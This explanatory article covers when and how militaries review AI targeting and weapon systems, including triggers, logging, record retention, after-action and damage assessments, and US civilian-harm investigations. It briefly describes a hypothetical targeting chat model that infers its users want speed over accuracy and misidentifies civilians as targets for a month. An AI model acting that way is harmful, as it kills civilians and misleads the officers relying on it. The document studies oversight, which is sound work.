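# When to review military AI systems: triggers and timing of accountability reviews

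## What an accountability review is and what can set one off

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, advise commanders and guide weapons. An accountability review is any process in which the people responsible for such a system, or for how they used it, must explain themselves to a body that can judge what happened and act on it. The term covers both a squadron commander reviewing the night's flights with a crew and a criminal inquiry into civilian deaths. What triggers a review depends largely on who has the right to ask questions and how the answers will be used.

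### Two kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Delft, gives the example of the Fortem DroneHunter F700, an autonomous drone with radar control and AI that protects Ukrainian energy facilities from Russian attacks. Some governments prefer a narrower term, lethal autonomous weapon system. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) uses a definition from a working paper by the United States and Canada, in which the operator relies on the system to select and engage targets with lethal force and has not identified a specific target before activation. A drone that only brings down other drones may fall outside this definition. *Retaining Human Responsibility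 in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) leaves out "lethal", which the International Committee of the Red Cross and a number of states regard as superfluous. The wider term is better for reviews because an interceptor that kills nobody can still hit the wrong aircraft.

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a human decision. One example is object-recognition software that marks possible military vehicles in surveillance footage. An analyst looks at the alert, decides whether it is right and passes it to whoever has the authority to order an attack. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) calls for armed forces to write procedures for these steps.

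The distinction matters to a reviewer because it affects when the last human decision was made. Where software only recommends, a person decided whether to act on the recommendation, and the reviewer can ask that person what the screen showed and why they agreed with it. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision may have come earlier, when a commander chose to activate it in that place and for that long, so the reviewer asks about that choice and the testing and training behind it. The difference shrinks if the analyst approves every alert without checking it carefully, a habit of over-trusting machines that specialists call automation bias.

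States disagree about how much human judgment an autonomous weapon requires. At United Nations talks that ended in Geneva on 6 March 2026, several states pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but delegations remained sharply divided, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). States agree more about who is accountable. The expert group that holds these talks had already adopted the principle that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and Bo and colleagues start from that principle.

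### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Mark Bovens complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", so he defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior officer, a court, a parliament or an audit office. Much later work on AI has adopted this definition.

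The word "may" matters because, for Bovens, the possibility of consequences, whether or not they follow, separates giving account from handing over information. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude bodies such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but whose criticism can lead a parliament to press the minister. The consequence may also be a veto, where the forum blocks or amends what the actor decided.

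This definition distinguishes accountability from related concepts such as transparency and control. A defence ministry that publishes figures on its air strikes is being transparent, but it is giving account only if a particular body can question it about them and judge its answers. An order that confines a weapon to a fixed area is a form of control, because it directs conduct beforehand without requiring anyone to justify their actions.

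Responsibility is broader than accountability. It can be forward-looking, about what someone ought to do, or backward-looking, about what they did. Verdiesen treats accountability as one form of backward-looking responsibility. For example, a commander who is responsible for a weapon before launching it is accountable for it afterwards.

Liability is narrower because it means answering under a legal rule that attaches a consequence. Bo and colleagues concentrate on two forms. A state is responsible for breaches of international humanitarian law (IHL, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict) by anyone whose acts the law attributes to it. An individual can be criminally responsible for a war crime, for instance by using an autonomous weapon with the intent to attack civilians or knowing that it will cause them excessive harm. Whether recklessness is enough is still disputed, and many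 software failures will involve neither intent nor knowledge.

The debate over the "accountability gap" is about liability. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, describes the gap as the difficulty of attributing criminal responsibility for war crimes to people who had little or no control over the weapon. West argues that there need not be a gap because the existing doctrines of command responsibility and state responsibility are sufficient. Even where no court could convict anybody, a forum can make a commander explain the decision to activate a weapon, judge the explanation inadequate and take the weapon out of service.

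### Seven triggers

A trigger is the event, date or request that requires or allows someone to open a review. A threshold is how strong the evidence or how serious the harm must be before the trigger counts, and a deadline is the time allowed for a step. For example, a regulation might require a unit to open a review within three days of any flight in which a drone strayed more than 500 metres outside its area. Leaving the area is the trigger, 500 metres is the threshold and three days is the deadline.

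Verdiesen identifies five triggers by asking when each of Bovens's types of forum would act. Political forums act after a mission, or after an incident that calls for a hearing. Courts act after a violation of the law, and auditors and similar bodies act on request. Professional bodies act when someone has breached internal regulations or a code of conduct. Bovens also included interest groups and the public as a possible forum, but Verdiesen leaves them out, reasoning that they have no formal process and no power to judge and sanction. A campaign group can still make the allegation that prompts another forum to act.

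Two more triggers concern the system itself rather than any particular use of it: a scheduled date, and a change in the system or in what people know about it. These matter more for AI systems than for a rifle, because a supplier can retrain the software and some systems keep learning from their users' data after delivery. The examples in the table all concern an imaginary interceptor drone that guards a power station.

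| Trigger | Example | Must something have gone wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| End of a mission | The drone lands after a night's patrol | No |
| Incident | It brings down a friendly drone, or nearly does | Yes, though a malfunction or near miss is enough |
| Suspected violation of law | Radio records suggest that the crew launched it at an aircraft they knew to be civilian | There must be grounds for suspicion |
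| Request from an authority | A parliamentary committee asks how the ministry tested it | No |
| Breach of a professional code | An engineer signed off a test that nobody had run | Yes, though nobody need have come to harm |
| Date in the calendar | A year has passed since the last approval | No |
| Change in the system or in what is known about it | Another user finds that the software confuses two types of aircraft | No |

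Verdiesen derived the five-part list from a theory of forums rather than a survey of what armed forces do, and some of the pairings are loose. Most reviews at the end of a mission, for example, stay inside the unit and never reach a politician. The triggers can also overlap. If the interceptor hit a civilian helicopter, the unit would still hold its usual review of the mission, but the crash would also be an incident. It might raise a suspicion that the crew had broken the law, which can create a legal duty to investigate, and a parliamentary committee would probably want to hear from the minister. One review can also set off another. In Verdiesen's example of a professional breach, the unit discovers during its after-action review (the discussion that follows a mission) that the weapon deviated from criteria fixed before the flight.

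An actor who answers to several forums faces what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Each forum applies its own criteria, and they are likely to reach different judgements. The interceptor's crew might satisfy a prosecutor completely while the engineers conclude that nobody should fly the interceptor again, and both judgements could be right.

Research on AI in general sorts triggers differently. Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability*, searched five databases, kept 67 of the 880 articles they found and coded what each contained about accountability. They ended up with three groups of trigger:

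1. errors and biases, where a system does not perform as people expect of it;
2. harmful consequences of using a system;
3. violations of contract or law, with war crimes at the extreme end.

All of these triggers are things that have gone wrong. The list leaves out the end of a mission and a request from an authority, either of which can start a review of a system that has worked perfectly. It also leaves out breaches of professional codes, because Nguyen and colleagues place professional standards among the criteria by which a forum judges. A code is first a standard for judging conduct, but so is law, which they list both as a criterion and, once someone has broken it, as a trigger. It is hard to see why codes should not be listed as both too.

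The synthesis lists breach of contract as a trigger, but Verdiesen's military list does not, which is a real omission where private firms supply the software. The military list also has no separate heading for errors and biases. A malfunction counts as an incident even if it harms nobody, but discovering a bias in the training data changes what is known about the system, which is a good reason for adding the system triggers to the original five. The synthesis reflects what scholars write about, much of it on ethics and governance in general, with some articles on health care and education. It doesn't show how often any of these triggers sets off a review in an armed force.

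### Learning and assigning responsibility

People open reviews to learn how to improve the next mission and to establish who must answer for the last one. Persi Paoli and Afina recommend extending several existing military tools to AI, and together these tools serve both purposes. After-action reviews would examine how the AI performed and what unintended effects it had. Logbooks and automatic audit trails would help a unit run its operations and let investigators reconstruct an alleged violation of IHL.

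The same record can help an operator improve and help an investigator decide whom to charge. Operators know this, and those who expect their words to reach a prosecutor have a reason to say as little as possible. Near misses are the easiest thing to keep quiet about because nobody else may have noticed them. A promise not to punish people for what they say should bring out fuller accounts, but it may prevent investigators from using the best evidence of wrongdoing. Verdiesen, drawing on studies of feedback in development aid, reports that the greatest barrier to such systems appears to be the incentives that shape managers and organisations. Aid agencies are very different from military targeting teams, but soldiers are probably no less sensitive to incentives of this kind.

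Learning also requires less proof than punishment. A unit that suspects its software of mistaking ambulances for army trucks can stop using it the same evening, but a court needs more than suspicion to convict, and the accused needs time to prepare a defence. The two purposes also differ in who should be held to account. Bovens describes a problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that an outsider can hardly tell who did what. Military AI adds developers and data suppliers to an already long chain of command. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its head, any member of it, or each person in proportion to their contribution. Bovens finds the individual approach morally far more adequate than blaming the head or the whole group, and for punishment that seems right. For learning, it is often better to hold the organisation to account,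 because the fault may lie in a training set or a handover that no single person controlled.

Judgement and learning overlap, because officials who expect to face a forum adjust their conduct beforehand, as Bovens points out. By his definition, a review counts as accountability only if it can have consequences, but these need not fall on the operator. If the forum can ground the drone or make the ministry change the limits on its use, it can be lenient with a crew that spoke frankly and still have an effect.

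### Four intervals

Verdiesen concludes that nobody can set a fixed time frame for all these processes, because it depends on the type of accountability at stake. That is true of a single time limit for the whole period from the event to the end of the matter. It is less of an obstacle if one divides that period into four intervals, each of which can have its own deadline.

The time from event to report, which ends when someone tells a person who can act on it, affects how much evidence survives. Bo and colleagues note that the digital logs of autonomous weapons could make it easier to trace conduct back to people, although the opacity of AI makes it harder. But a log is useful only if somebody secures it before the system overwrites it.

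After a report is made, an initial assessment decides whether an investigation is necessary and, if so, what kind. The threshold applies at this stage, and a case can remain here indefinitely if the rules set a deadline for finishing investigations but not for starting them. Once an investigation opens, the reviewing body gathers evidence, hears the actor and reaches its judgement. Verdiesen's caution holds best for this later stage, since a unit can often finish a mission review within a day, but no one could promise that for a war-crimes trial.

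The time from finding to correction ends when someone changes the software, the training or the rules of use, or withdraws the system. Until then, every other unit with the same software runs the same risk, however quickly the reviewers reached their finding. Verdiesen identifies a missing link between a review and the requirements for the next deployment, and suggests giving this task to the committees that conduct legal weapons reviews, which check whether a state can lawfully use a new weapon.

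The reporting period does not start at the same point for every trigger. A review scheduled for a set date has no event to report, and a parliamentary request may concern something that happened years before. The starting point is harder to define when a fault is discovered late. Software may have misread a certain kind of vehicle for months before an analyst noticed, and whoever writes the rules has to specify whether the reporting period runs from the first error or from when somebody learned of it.

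## Recording and reviewing every mission

Armed forces have to record every mission, including uneventful ones, because every later review depends on those records and nobody can tell at the time which missions a prosecutor or a parliament will ask about. If an analyst notices in June that software has misread a certain kind of vehicle since January, they can trace the consequences only if somebody kept the records from January onward. The routine review after each mission is the first chance to notice that a record is missing.

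### What to record

The usual starting point is *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law* (2019), which Noam Lubell, Jelena Pejic and Claire Simmons wrote for the Geneva Academy and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Under Guideline 1, forces should routinely record their military operations as far as circumstances allow. Under Guideline 2, the people present at the scene of an incident should take whatever steps are feasible to secure evidence. For an ordinary weapon, the record might consist of orders, radio traffic, video and coordinates. At the scene, soldiers might photograph the damage, collect fragments and take the names of witnesses before anyone clears the site.

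After an air strike, the attacking force often does not reach the scene. In *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), Hathaway and Khan studied more than 1,300 US military assessments of claims that air strikes in Iraq and Syria had harmed civilians between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan, a journalist, had obtained the assessments by suing the Department of Defense. Officials visited the site in only one case and interviewed survivors or eyewitnesses directly in only one more. Otherwise, they relied almost entirely on what the military had recorded.

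When a military AI system makes an error, some of the evidence is stored in computers. If an interceptor drone guarding a power station brings down a helicopter, someone should copy the memory of the drone and its control station, and block software updates until that is done, because an update could replace the version that made the error. The routine record of each mission also needs entries that aren't needed for a rifle or a conventional missile.

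| Entry | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which other units ran the same software, and whether engineers can reproduce the error |
| Inputs, such as images and intelligence reports | What the system had to work with, and how old it was |
| Outputs, including options the system ranked lower | Whether the system proposed the target or a person added it |
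| Prompts | Whether the wording of a question affected the answer |
| Confidence scores and the cut-off in use | Whether the unit had lowered the bar |
| Operator actions | Who accepted, changed or rejected each recommendation |
| Time from display to approval | Whether anyone could have checked the recommendation |

Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, suggests that design standards could require a system to log every pair of input and output, much as an airliner's black box or the Aegis naval combat system records data. Aegis recordings helped investigators after the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Members of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's data showed that it had been climbing. Without the recordings, investigators would have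 had little evidence that the crew was mistaken.

When people question a system in ordinary language, their prompts are part of its input. Kwik describes a hypothetical chat system that helps officers analyse targets. Under pressure, the officers word their questions urgently, and the model infers that they want speed more than accuracy. For a month it misidentifies civilians as targets, until a campaign group's report exposes the errors. A reviewer with only the list of approved targets could see that many were wrong but would have little chance of finding out why. Kwik cites research showing that the wording of a prompt can change a large model's output in unforeseen ways.

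A confidence score is a number that indicates how likely a model's output is to be correct. It means little without the cut-off, since a score of 80 per cent passes if the unit has set the cut-off at 75 and fails if it is 90. The reviewer needs to know who set the cut-off and whether anyone changed it. The score is also not necessarily a true probability, so outputs scored at 80 per cent may be wrong much more often than one time in five, particularly in conditions that the model's developers did not test.

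The log should also preserve what people changed. Hathaway and Khan describe a planned strike on a house that planners took to be sleeping quarters used only by Islamic State. Shortly beforehand, someone spotted three children on the roof. By the next day the planners had added the children to the casualty estimate, but they had also reclassified the house as a weapons factory. That made it a more valuable target, which they could attack without a higher authority's review despite the children. The strike went ahead. Reporters from the *New York Times* later found that it had killed twelve civilians and found no evidence of an Islamic State target at the point of impact. The final entry alone would not have shown that the planners reclassified the house after the children were seen. In a decision-support system the same change might take a few clicks, so the log should keep the old value,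 the new one and the name of whoever made the change.

The time an analyst takes to approve a target can help a reviewer tell a real check from automation bias. Four seconds is hardly enough to study an image, unless the analyst has already studied the same target. A long interval proves even less, because the analyst may have been doing something else, or may have waited before clicking because they knew the time was being monitored. Approval times are more useful when compared across hundreds of approvals. A supervisor should investigate if an analyst spends as few seconds on a van outside a clinic as on a tank in open desert.

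Even a detailed log records only what the system detected and did, so the entry for a civilian wrongly identified as a soldier can look the same as the entry for a correctly identified soldier. In another of Kwik's hypothetical cases, autonomous drones kill several civilians because a pattern on local clothing, seen from a particular angle, confuses the software. Each log might show a normal engagement. Discovering the mistake requires information from outside the system, such as footage from another aircraft, a witness's account or hospital records.

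The armed force may not hold its own logs. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations for US national security agencies, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) count monitoring and sustainment as part of fielding a system. If a supplier does that work or runs the model on its own servers, investigators may have to ask it for evidence about its own product. A contract can avoid this by requiring the supplier to give the force a copy of the logs as the system produces them, in a format the force's staff can read, and to stop deleting data as soon as it hears of an incident. Kwik adds that states with limited resources could require manufacturers to build monitoring into the design.

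### How long to keep the records

A force should keep its records for longer than the slowest trigger for a review takes to arrive. That trigger is likely to be an outside allegation or a court case. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Investigation into suspected civilian casualties* shows how long the delay can be. In March 2023 the ministry told parliament that it had started to investigate a 2016 Dutch air strike on Mosul after a broadcaster and a newspaper provided new information. If the ministry had deleted its records after five years, they would have been gone for about two years by then.

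Another case on the ministry's list took more than twice as long. In 2007 Dutch forces attacked a residential compound during the battle of Chora in Afghanistan, and in 2022 a court ruled that the state could not sufficiently show that the compound was a legitimate military objective. The state accepted that it must pay compensation. A government that has to justify an attack fifteen years later needs its records of the attack at least as much as its accusers do. Those records may be needed even later, because the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, sets no time limit for prosecuting war crimes.

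Allegations that arrive late often concern missions that nobody flagged at the time, so keeping full records only for missions that visibly went wrong would leave gaps. A better way to save on storage is to keep the logs of every mission and the video from around each engagement, and delete some of the rest. But this can still lose important evidence, because hours of uneventful footage can be the best evidence that a family lived in a building. After reviewing a strike that hit two homes in Mosul in 2015, US officers concluded that more video before the strike might have revealed women and domestic activity.

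The force should also keep a working copy of each version of the model and the software needed to run it. Engineers can see from the log what the system did with one image, but they need the model to test what it would have done if the light had been better or the vehicle a different colour. If the system keeps learning after delivery, engineers need regular snapshots of the model.

Records are useful only if reviewers can find them. In the US files, one officer reviewing a February 2017 strike on Mosul at first got only a few seconds of footage, which showed no casualties. After several more attempts, the officer got the full video, which showed the blast reaching civilians. The officer wrote that without it there would have been "insufficient evidence" to accept the allegation. Another officer closed a claim that a strike on al-Bab in Syria had killed twelve civilians, because the three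 strikes in the area had no footage or chat logs.

More than half of the rejected allegations failed because the military could find no strike in the area. Yet one of its officers had warned that the strike log "is not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes". For one strike in Mosul, the logged position was more than eight kilometres from the target, on the other side of the city.

In effect, the military's missing records counted against the people who made the allegations. A regulation could reverse this. If a unit could not produce a log it was required to keep, the reviewer would leave the case open and treat the missing log as a separate incident.

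### From debrief to battle damage assessment

The debrief comes first, normally within hours of the crew's return. The crew or operators describe what they saw and did to a commander or an intelligence officer while they still remember it well. After a mission with AI, someone who can read the system's log should attend too. The debriefer should hear the operators' account before showing them the log, since people tend to adjust their memories to fit a record. The questions at this stage are factual:

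- Which version of the software was running, and had anyone changed its settings?
- Did it do anything that the operators did not expect?
- When did they overrule it, and did it respond?
- Did conditions differ from those in testing?

A decision-support system that runs day and night has no natural end of mission to prompt a debrief. Its users need to set one, such as the change of shift, or the debrief will never take place.

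The after-action review brings the wider unit together, often later the same day or within the next few days. A leader or facilitator guides the discussion, and junior members are supposed to speak as freely as senior ones. In the US Army's format, participants compare what was supposed to happen with what did happen, ask why the two differed, and decide what to do next time. This works for AI only if someone wrote down beforehand what the system was supposed to do. For example, if one alert in twenty was false during testing and one in six was false last night, a unit that doesn't know the testing rate may assume last night's rate is normal and not ask whether fog, a new camera or enemy decoys explain the change.

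Units naturally discuss the cases in which someone overruled the software, but automation bias is found in the cases where everyone agreed with it. A unit can check for this bias by taking some recommendations that analysts accepted and showing the same images to a colleague who has not seen the software's answer. If the colleague regularly reaches a different conclusion, the original analysts may have been approving recommendations without much thought.

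Battle damage assessment is a separate task, usually for intelligence analysts, who estimate from video and other imagery what an attack achieved. NATO distinguishes physical, functional and system assessment. After a strike on a radar, analysts would ask whether the bomb damaged it, whether it can still track aircraft, and whether the enemy's air defences as a whole are weaker. They may be able to judge the physical damage within hours, but the effect on the whole network may take far longer. Where AI helped to choose the target, they should also ask whether the software identified the object correctly, because the usual measure counts a destroyed lorry as a success even if it was civilian.

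Mistakes in assessing a strike can reinforce mistakes in choosing the target. Hathaway and Khan recount how a US task force looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa in November 2016 saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. It struck a truck that had left the compound, thought it saw secondary explosions, and treated these as confirmation. It then obtained approval to strike three of the buildings. A later assessment found no ammonium nitrate or secondary explosions, and accepted that two civilians had died. The compound was more likely a cotton gin. This case did not involve AI, but the danger is greater if engineers retrain a model on its confirmed successes, because a false confirmation would teach it to repeat the error.

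The results go into the assessment phase, the last of six in NATO's targeting cycle. "Assessment" here means much more than the initial screening of an allegation. NATO doctrine, as quoted by Kwik, describes it as measuring how far an operation has produced the desired effects and recommending further action. Intelligence and targeting staff carry out most of the assessment, and the commander decides whether to strike again or change the plan. An AI-specific version would involve comparing the system's predictions, including any estimate of civilian casualties, with what happened, and considering whether to change the limits on its use before the next mission.

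Kwik considers three responses reasonable if reports from several platoons show that the drones are misidentifying local civilians. A commander might stop using the drones, fly them only where surveillance has found no local civilians, or keep them for defence against attacks in empty areas. It would be unreasonable to keep flying them wherever nobody in distinctive clothing could be seen, because the commander would know only that the errors involved local people. That the clothing caused the errors would be a guess, and the restriction should be broad enough to protect people if the guess is wrong.

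### Sending the report to prosecutors

In most countries these reviews stay within the armed forces, but in the Netherlands the military routinely writes an after-action report when it has used force, and the report goes to both the Chief of Defence and the Public Prosecution Service. The prosecutors are independent of the defence ministry, so they can spot problems that the unit overlooked or chose not to mention. The practice is still in place, but it rests on policy rather than legislation, so a government can change it more easily.

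A report on an AI-assisted strike should have the relevant part of the log attached, because a prosecutor can judge only what the report contains. A sentence such as "The system identified a hostile vehicle" leaves out the confidence score, the age of the imagery and how long anyone looked at it.

The prospect of prosecution can affect how soldiers behave in action, as well as making them more guarded in what they report. In 2004 the prosecution of a Dutch marine, Eric O., for killing an Iraqi man made some of his colleagues anxious about using their weapons at all, although the courts acquitted him. The practice of reviewing every mission also developed when missions were fairly small. In a large war, prosecutors could receive hundreds of reports a day. Either they would stop reading most of them, or the ministry would have to take over the first examination.

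### What routine reviews missed in Iraq and Syria

Hathaway and Khan trace many of the US failures to the purpose of battle damage assessment. The military took video after a strike to see whether it had used force effectively against the enemy, and it usually assigned nobody to look for harmed civilians. It usually looked for them only after someone alleged harm, and most of the allegations in the files came from Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian casualties. In most of the cases the military examined, therefore, the routine review had not identified possible civilian harm.

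The footage was poorly suited to the task. It often lasted only seconds or minutes, so it could end before people who feared a second strike went to help the wounded. Cameras could not see into buildings or under the covers that shade cars and market stalls. In many cases, the unit that carried out the strike also examined the allegation. One special operations unit dismissed an allegation in a single paragraph that gave no details of what its footage showed.

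The military learned little even from the cases it accepted as credible, in which it judged that a strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties. Just under 12 per cent led to a full investigation, and only a quarter produced any further review, recommendation or lesson. The forms had no boxes for recording causes, so an officer who wanted to know how often units mistook children for objects would have had to read the files one by one.

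The figures on misidentification matter most for AI, because target-recognition software is liable to misidentify targets too. According to the *New York Times* analysis that Hathaway and Khan cite, misidentification played a part in only 4 per cent of the cases that the military accepted, but was a major factor in 17 per cent of the incidents at sites that reporters visited. The reporters did not choose the sites at random, so the true difference may be larger or smaller. But a review based on aerial video could plausibly miss this kind of error, because the reviewer sees much the same picture that misled the people who chose the target.

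These records end in January 2018, and Hathaway and Khan limit their criticism to the period they examined. Later research found that some of the underlying problems had persisted. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), which draws on a review that Congress ordered and RAND carried out in 2020 and 2021, reports that dealing with civilian harm was almost always a part-time, secondary duty, both in the Pentagon and in the field. The full study, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, argues that assessing harm after strikes deserves attention alongside preventing it, partly because forces learn from the results.

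### A thousand strikes in a day

Assigning someone to look for civilian harm is harder when AI speeds up target selection. Newsweek (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Palantir's Maven system had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, in a war in which one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes a day and each needs 30 minutes of review. Reviewing one day's strikes would take 500 staff hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. Approving the same strikes would take less than 17 hours if an operator spent one minute on each, so three people could do it in one shift. With 20 reviewers, the force could review 320 strikes a day, and the backlog would grow by 680 a day. After ten days, 6,800 strikes would be waiting, and the reviewers would need about three more weeks to clear them even if the fighting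 stopped.

A force able to carry out 1,000 strikes a day could probably find 63 reviewers, but supplying them with evidence may be harder. During the battles for Mosul and Raqqa, surveillance drones were in such demand that they could collect only limited footage before and after strikes. Kwik acknowledges that tracking civilian harm after every attack could take equipment and staff away from other work. Reviewing every strike would therefore still miss whatever the cameras did not record. Hurried reviewers may also approve files without checking them properly, as hurried analysts do with alerts.

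Reviewing a random sample takes less time. A sample of 100 strikes takes 50 hours, or about six shifts, and no unit can predict which of its strikes will be included. The sample also gives a fair estimate of how common an error is, provided that reviewers can recognise the error when they see it. However, it can miss rare errors. If the software misidentified the target in 10 of 1,000 strikes, a random sample of 100 has about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it misidentified only one target, the chance is 10 per cent. Even if the sample contains no errors, there could still be nearly 30 among the 1,000 strikes, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence.

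Reviewers can instead choose the strikes that seem most likely to have gone wrong, such as those with low confidence scores, very quick approvals, missing footage or a school nearby, and any in the first days after a software update. This should find more errors per hour of review than a random sample, but only the kinds of error that someone anticipated. Nobody would have thought to flag the clothing pattern in Kwik's example. Selecting strikes by how many civilians planners expected to harm would be even worse, because planners who have not detected any civilians will expect to harm none. At the sites that *New York Times* reporters visited, failure to detect civilians beforehand accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries. Planners can also keep a strike out of the sample by changing its description, as they might have done with the house that became a weapons factory.

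The methods work better in combination. Software can check all 1,000 logs for missing entries with almost no staff time. Reviewers could then examine 100 strikes chosen by risk and 50 chosen at random, which would take 75 hours, or between nine and ten shifts. If errors keep appearing in random cases that the risk criteria did not select, the criteria need to change. For a few of the random cases each month, reviewers should spend days instead of half an hour and look beyond the military's own records by interviewing survivors, comparing hospital registers or visiting the site where that is safe. These longer investigations are the most likely to reveal a misidentification that looked correct on every screen.

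## Reviewing an incident

A unit that finds a mistake in its own logs has to report it to someone who can order an inquiry. An incident here means any event in military operations, including a near miss, that calls for attention because of harm, a malfunction or a possible breach of the rules. Official definitions are usually narrower. The United States has one procedure for accidents that damage equipment or injure people, another for attacks that may have harmed civilians, and a third for possible violations of the law of war. An AI failure that fits none of these procedures may never get a review, even if the unit recorded it well.

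### How a report travels

The Geneva Academy and Red Cross guidelines cover reporting in Guidelines 3 to 5. Guideline 3 requires commanders to report incidents up the chain of command. Guideline 4 covers everyone else in the force, who need a way to report without going through the commander they may be complaining about, and protection from reprisals if they use it. Guideline 5 covers allegations from outside the force, such as those from families, journalists or aid organisations.

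An analyst who rejects the same false alert every night, or a supplier's engineer who reads the error figures, will probably notice an AI failure before a commander does. US law forbids reprisals against service members who report wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general or their chain of command, and a separate statute protects contractors' employees. Both laws mainly cover reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement and danger to the public. An engineer who only suspects that a model has become less accurate may not be protected, so a force that wants such reports should extend the protection to good-faith reports of malfunctions.

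People outside the military need somewhere to send an allegation. US law requires the Pentagon to give the public a way to submit one. But after US forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars found that Southern Command had no mechanism for handling Airwars's evidence, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The Pentagon told Airwars to send the material to its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which by then had a staff of nine.

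A family can say when and where a bomb fell, but it cannot know whether software proposed the target. As baseline information, US rules require only the date, time and place, whether anyone may have been hurt or anything damaged, and whether US operations may have been the cause. Whoever receives the allegation therefore has to check the logs to find out whether the unit used AI.

### Reportable incidents

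In the United States, a "reportable incident" is one that credible information indicates may have involved a violation of the law of war. The threshold is low because nobody has to conclude that a violation took place. But the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) points out that civilian deaths alone do not meet it, because an attack can kill civilians without breaking the law.

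The Department of War's *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026) defines credible information as what a reasonable person would believe accurate enough for its intended use. (The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) By that definition, a hospital list too uncertain to support a published death toll could still be good enough to open a review. The memorandum forbids officials to cite figures from designated terrorist organisations as authoritative in public, but it does not forbid reviewers to follow up those figures.

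Australia and France have used broader categories. Australian defence instructions have long required units to report "notifiable incidents", which include deaths, serious injuries, suspected offences and other serious or sensitive matters. French units report an *événement grave*, or serious event, judged partly by the publicity it is likely to attract. Neither category requires anyone to suspect a breach of the law of war, which makes it easier to report an AI malfunction that has hurt somebody. The categories help less with a malfunction that has hurt nobody yet, because the unit may not consider it serious.

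### The safety investigation

When a US military drone crashes, the service that operated it opens a safety investigation under Department of Defense Instruction 6055.07, *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011, last amended in 2019). The instruction sorts accidents ("mishaps") into classes by cost or injury, whichever gives the higher class. According to the Naval Safety Command, the current cost thresholds date from October 2019.

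| Class | Cost of damage | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to just under $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital |
| C | $60,000 to just under $600,000 | At least one day away from work |
| D | $25,000 to just under $60,000 | Lesser injury that needs more than first aid |

An incident's class largely determines how senior the investigators are and how thorough the investigation is. The destruction of a crewed aircraft is Class A whatever the aircraft cost, but the loss of a drone from the smaller groups is classified only by its cost. The cost thresholds have also risen. The Class A threshold was $500,000 until 1989 and $1 million after that, and the Department of Defense (2009) then doubled it to $2 million. Raising the thresholds makes sense for aircraft that become more expensive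 every decade, but many of the systems that now carry AI are cheap. A $20,000 interceptor drone could crash into a field because of a software error without the incident reaching even Class D.

The investigators look for causes so that the service can prevent a repeat. They rely on the weight of the evidence and their professional judgement rather than a legal standard of proof. Each service sets its own timetable, and an Air Force board usually has about 30 days for a serious mishap. The investigators then report their findings and might recommend grounding a fleet or changing its software, but they cannot punish anyone.

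### Why safety testimony is shielded

Safety investigators can promise a witness confidentiality. The military then may not use the statement to discipline the witness, and the instruction also places limits on releasing it to courts, Congress and contractors. The promise is meant to encourage pilots to disclose mistakes, such as misreading a display, that they might hide if they feared punishment.

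This doesn't give the witness immunity. A separate legal or administrative investigation can examine the same crash, but it has to collect its own testimony. The Marine Corps, for example, coordinates its safety investigations with administrative ones, according to Semper Admin's *DODI 6055.07*, a reference page for Marines. A witness may therefore be interviewed twice about one flight, and can speak more frankly to the safety investigators.

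Legal protection is stronger for what people say in confidence than for physical facts. In *Machin v. Zuckert*, a 1963 case about an Air Force crash, a US appeals court protected testimony that investigators had obtained by promising confidentiality, but it did not give the same protection to mechanics' factual findings about the wreckage. An AI system's log is more like the wreckage than the testimony. If the log records every prompt, warning and click, a disciplinary investigator can learn much of what the operator did without the operator's confidential account. The promise of confidentiality then protects the operator less, though it still covers their explanation of why they clicked.

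### The command investigation

Commanders order an administrative investigation to establish facts or judge someone's conduct. The Army conducts these under Army Regulation 15-6, and the other services have their own equivalents. The commander appoints an investigating officer, normally senior to anyone whose conduct is in question, and gives that officer a list of questions and a deadline for the report. The 2016 edition of the regulation requires a preponderance of the evidence for findings, meaning they must be more likely true than not. After a legal review, the commander can accept, change or reject the findings. The investigation may lead to a reprimand, removal from post, referral to criminal investigators or a change in procedure.

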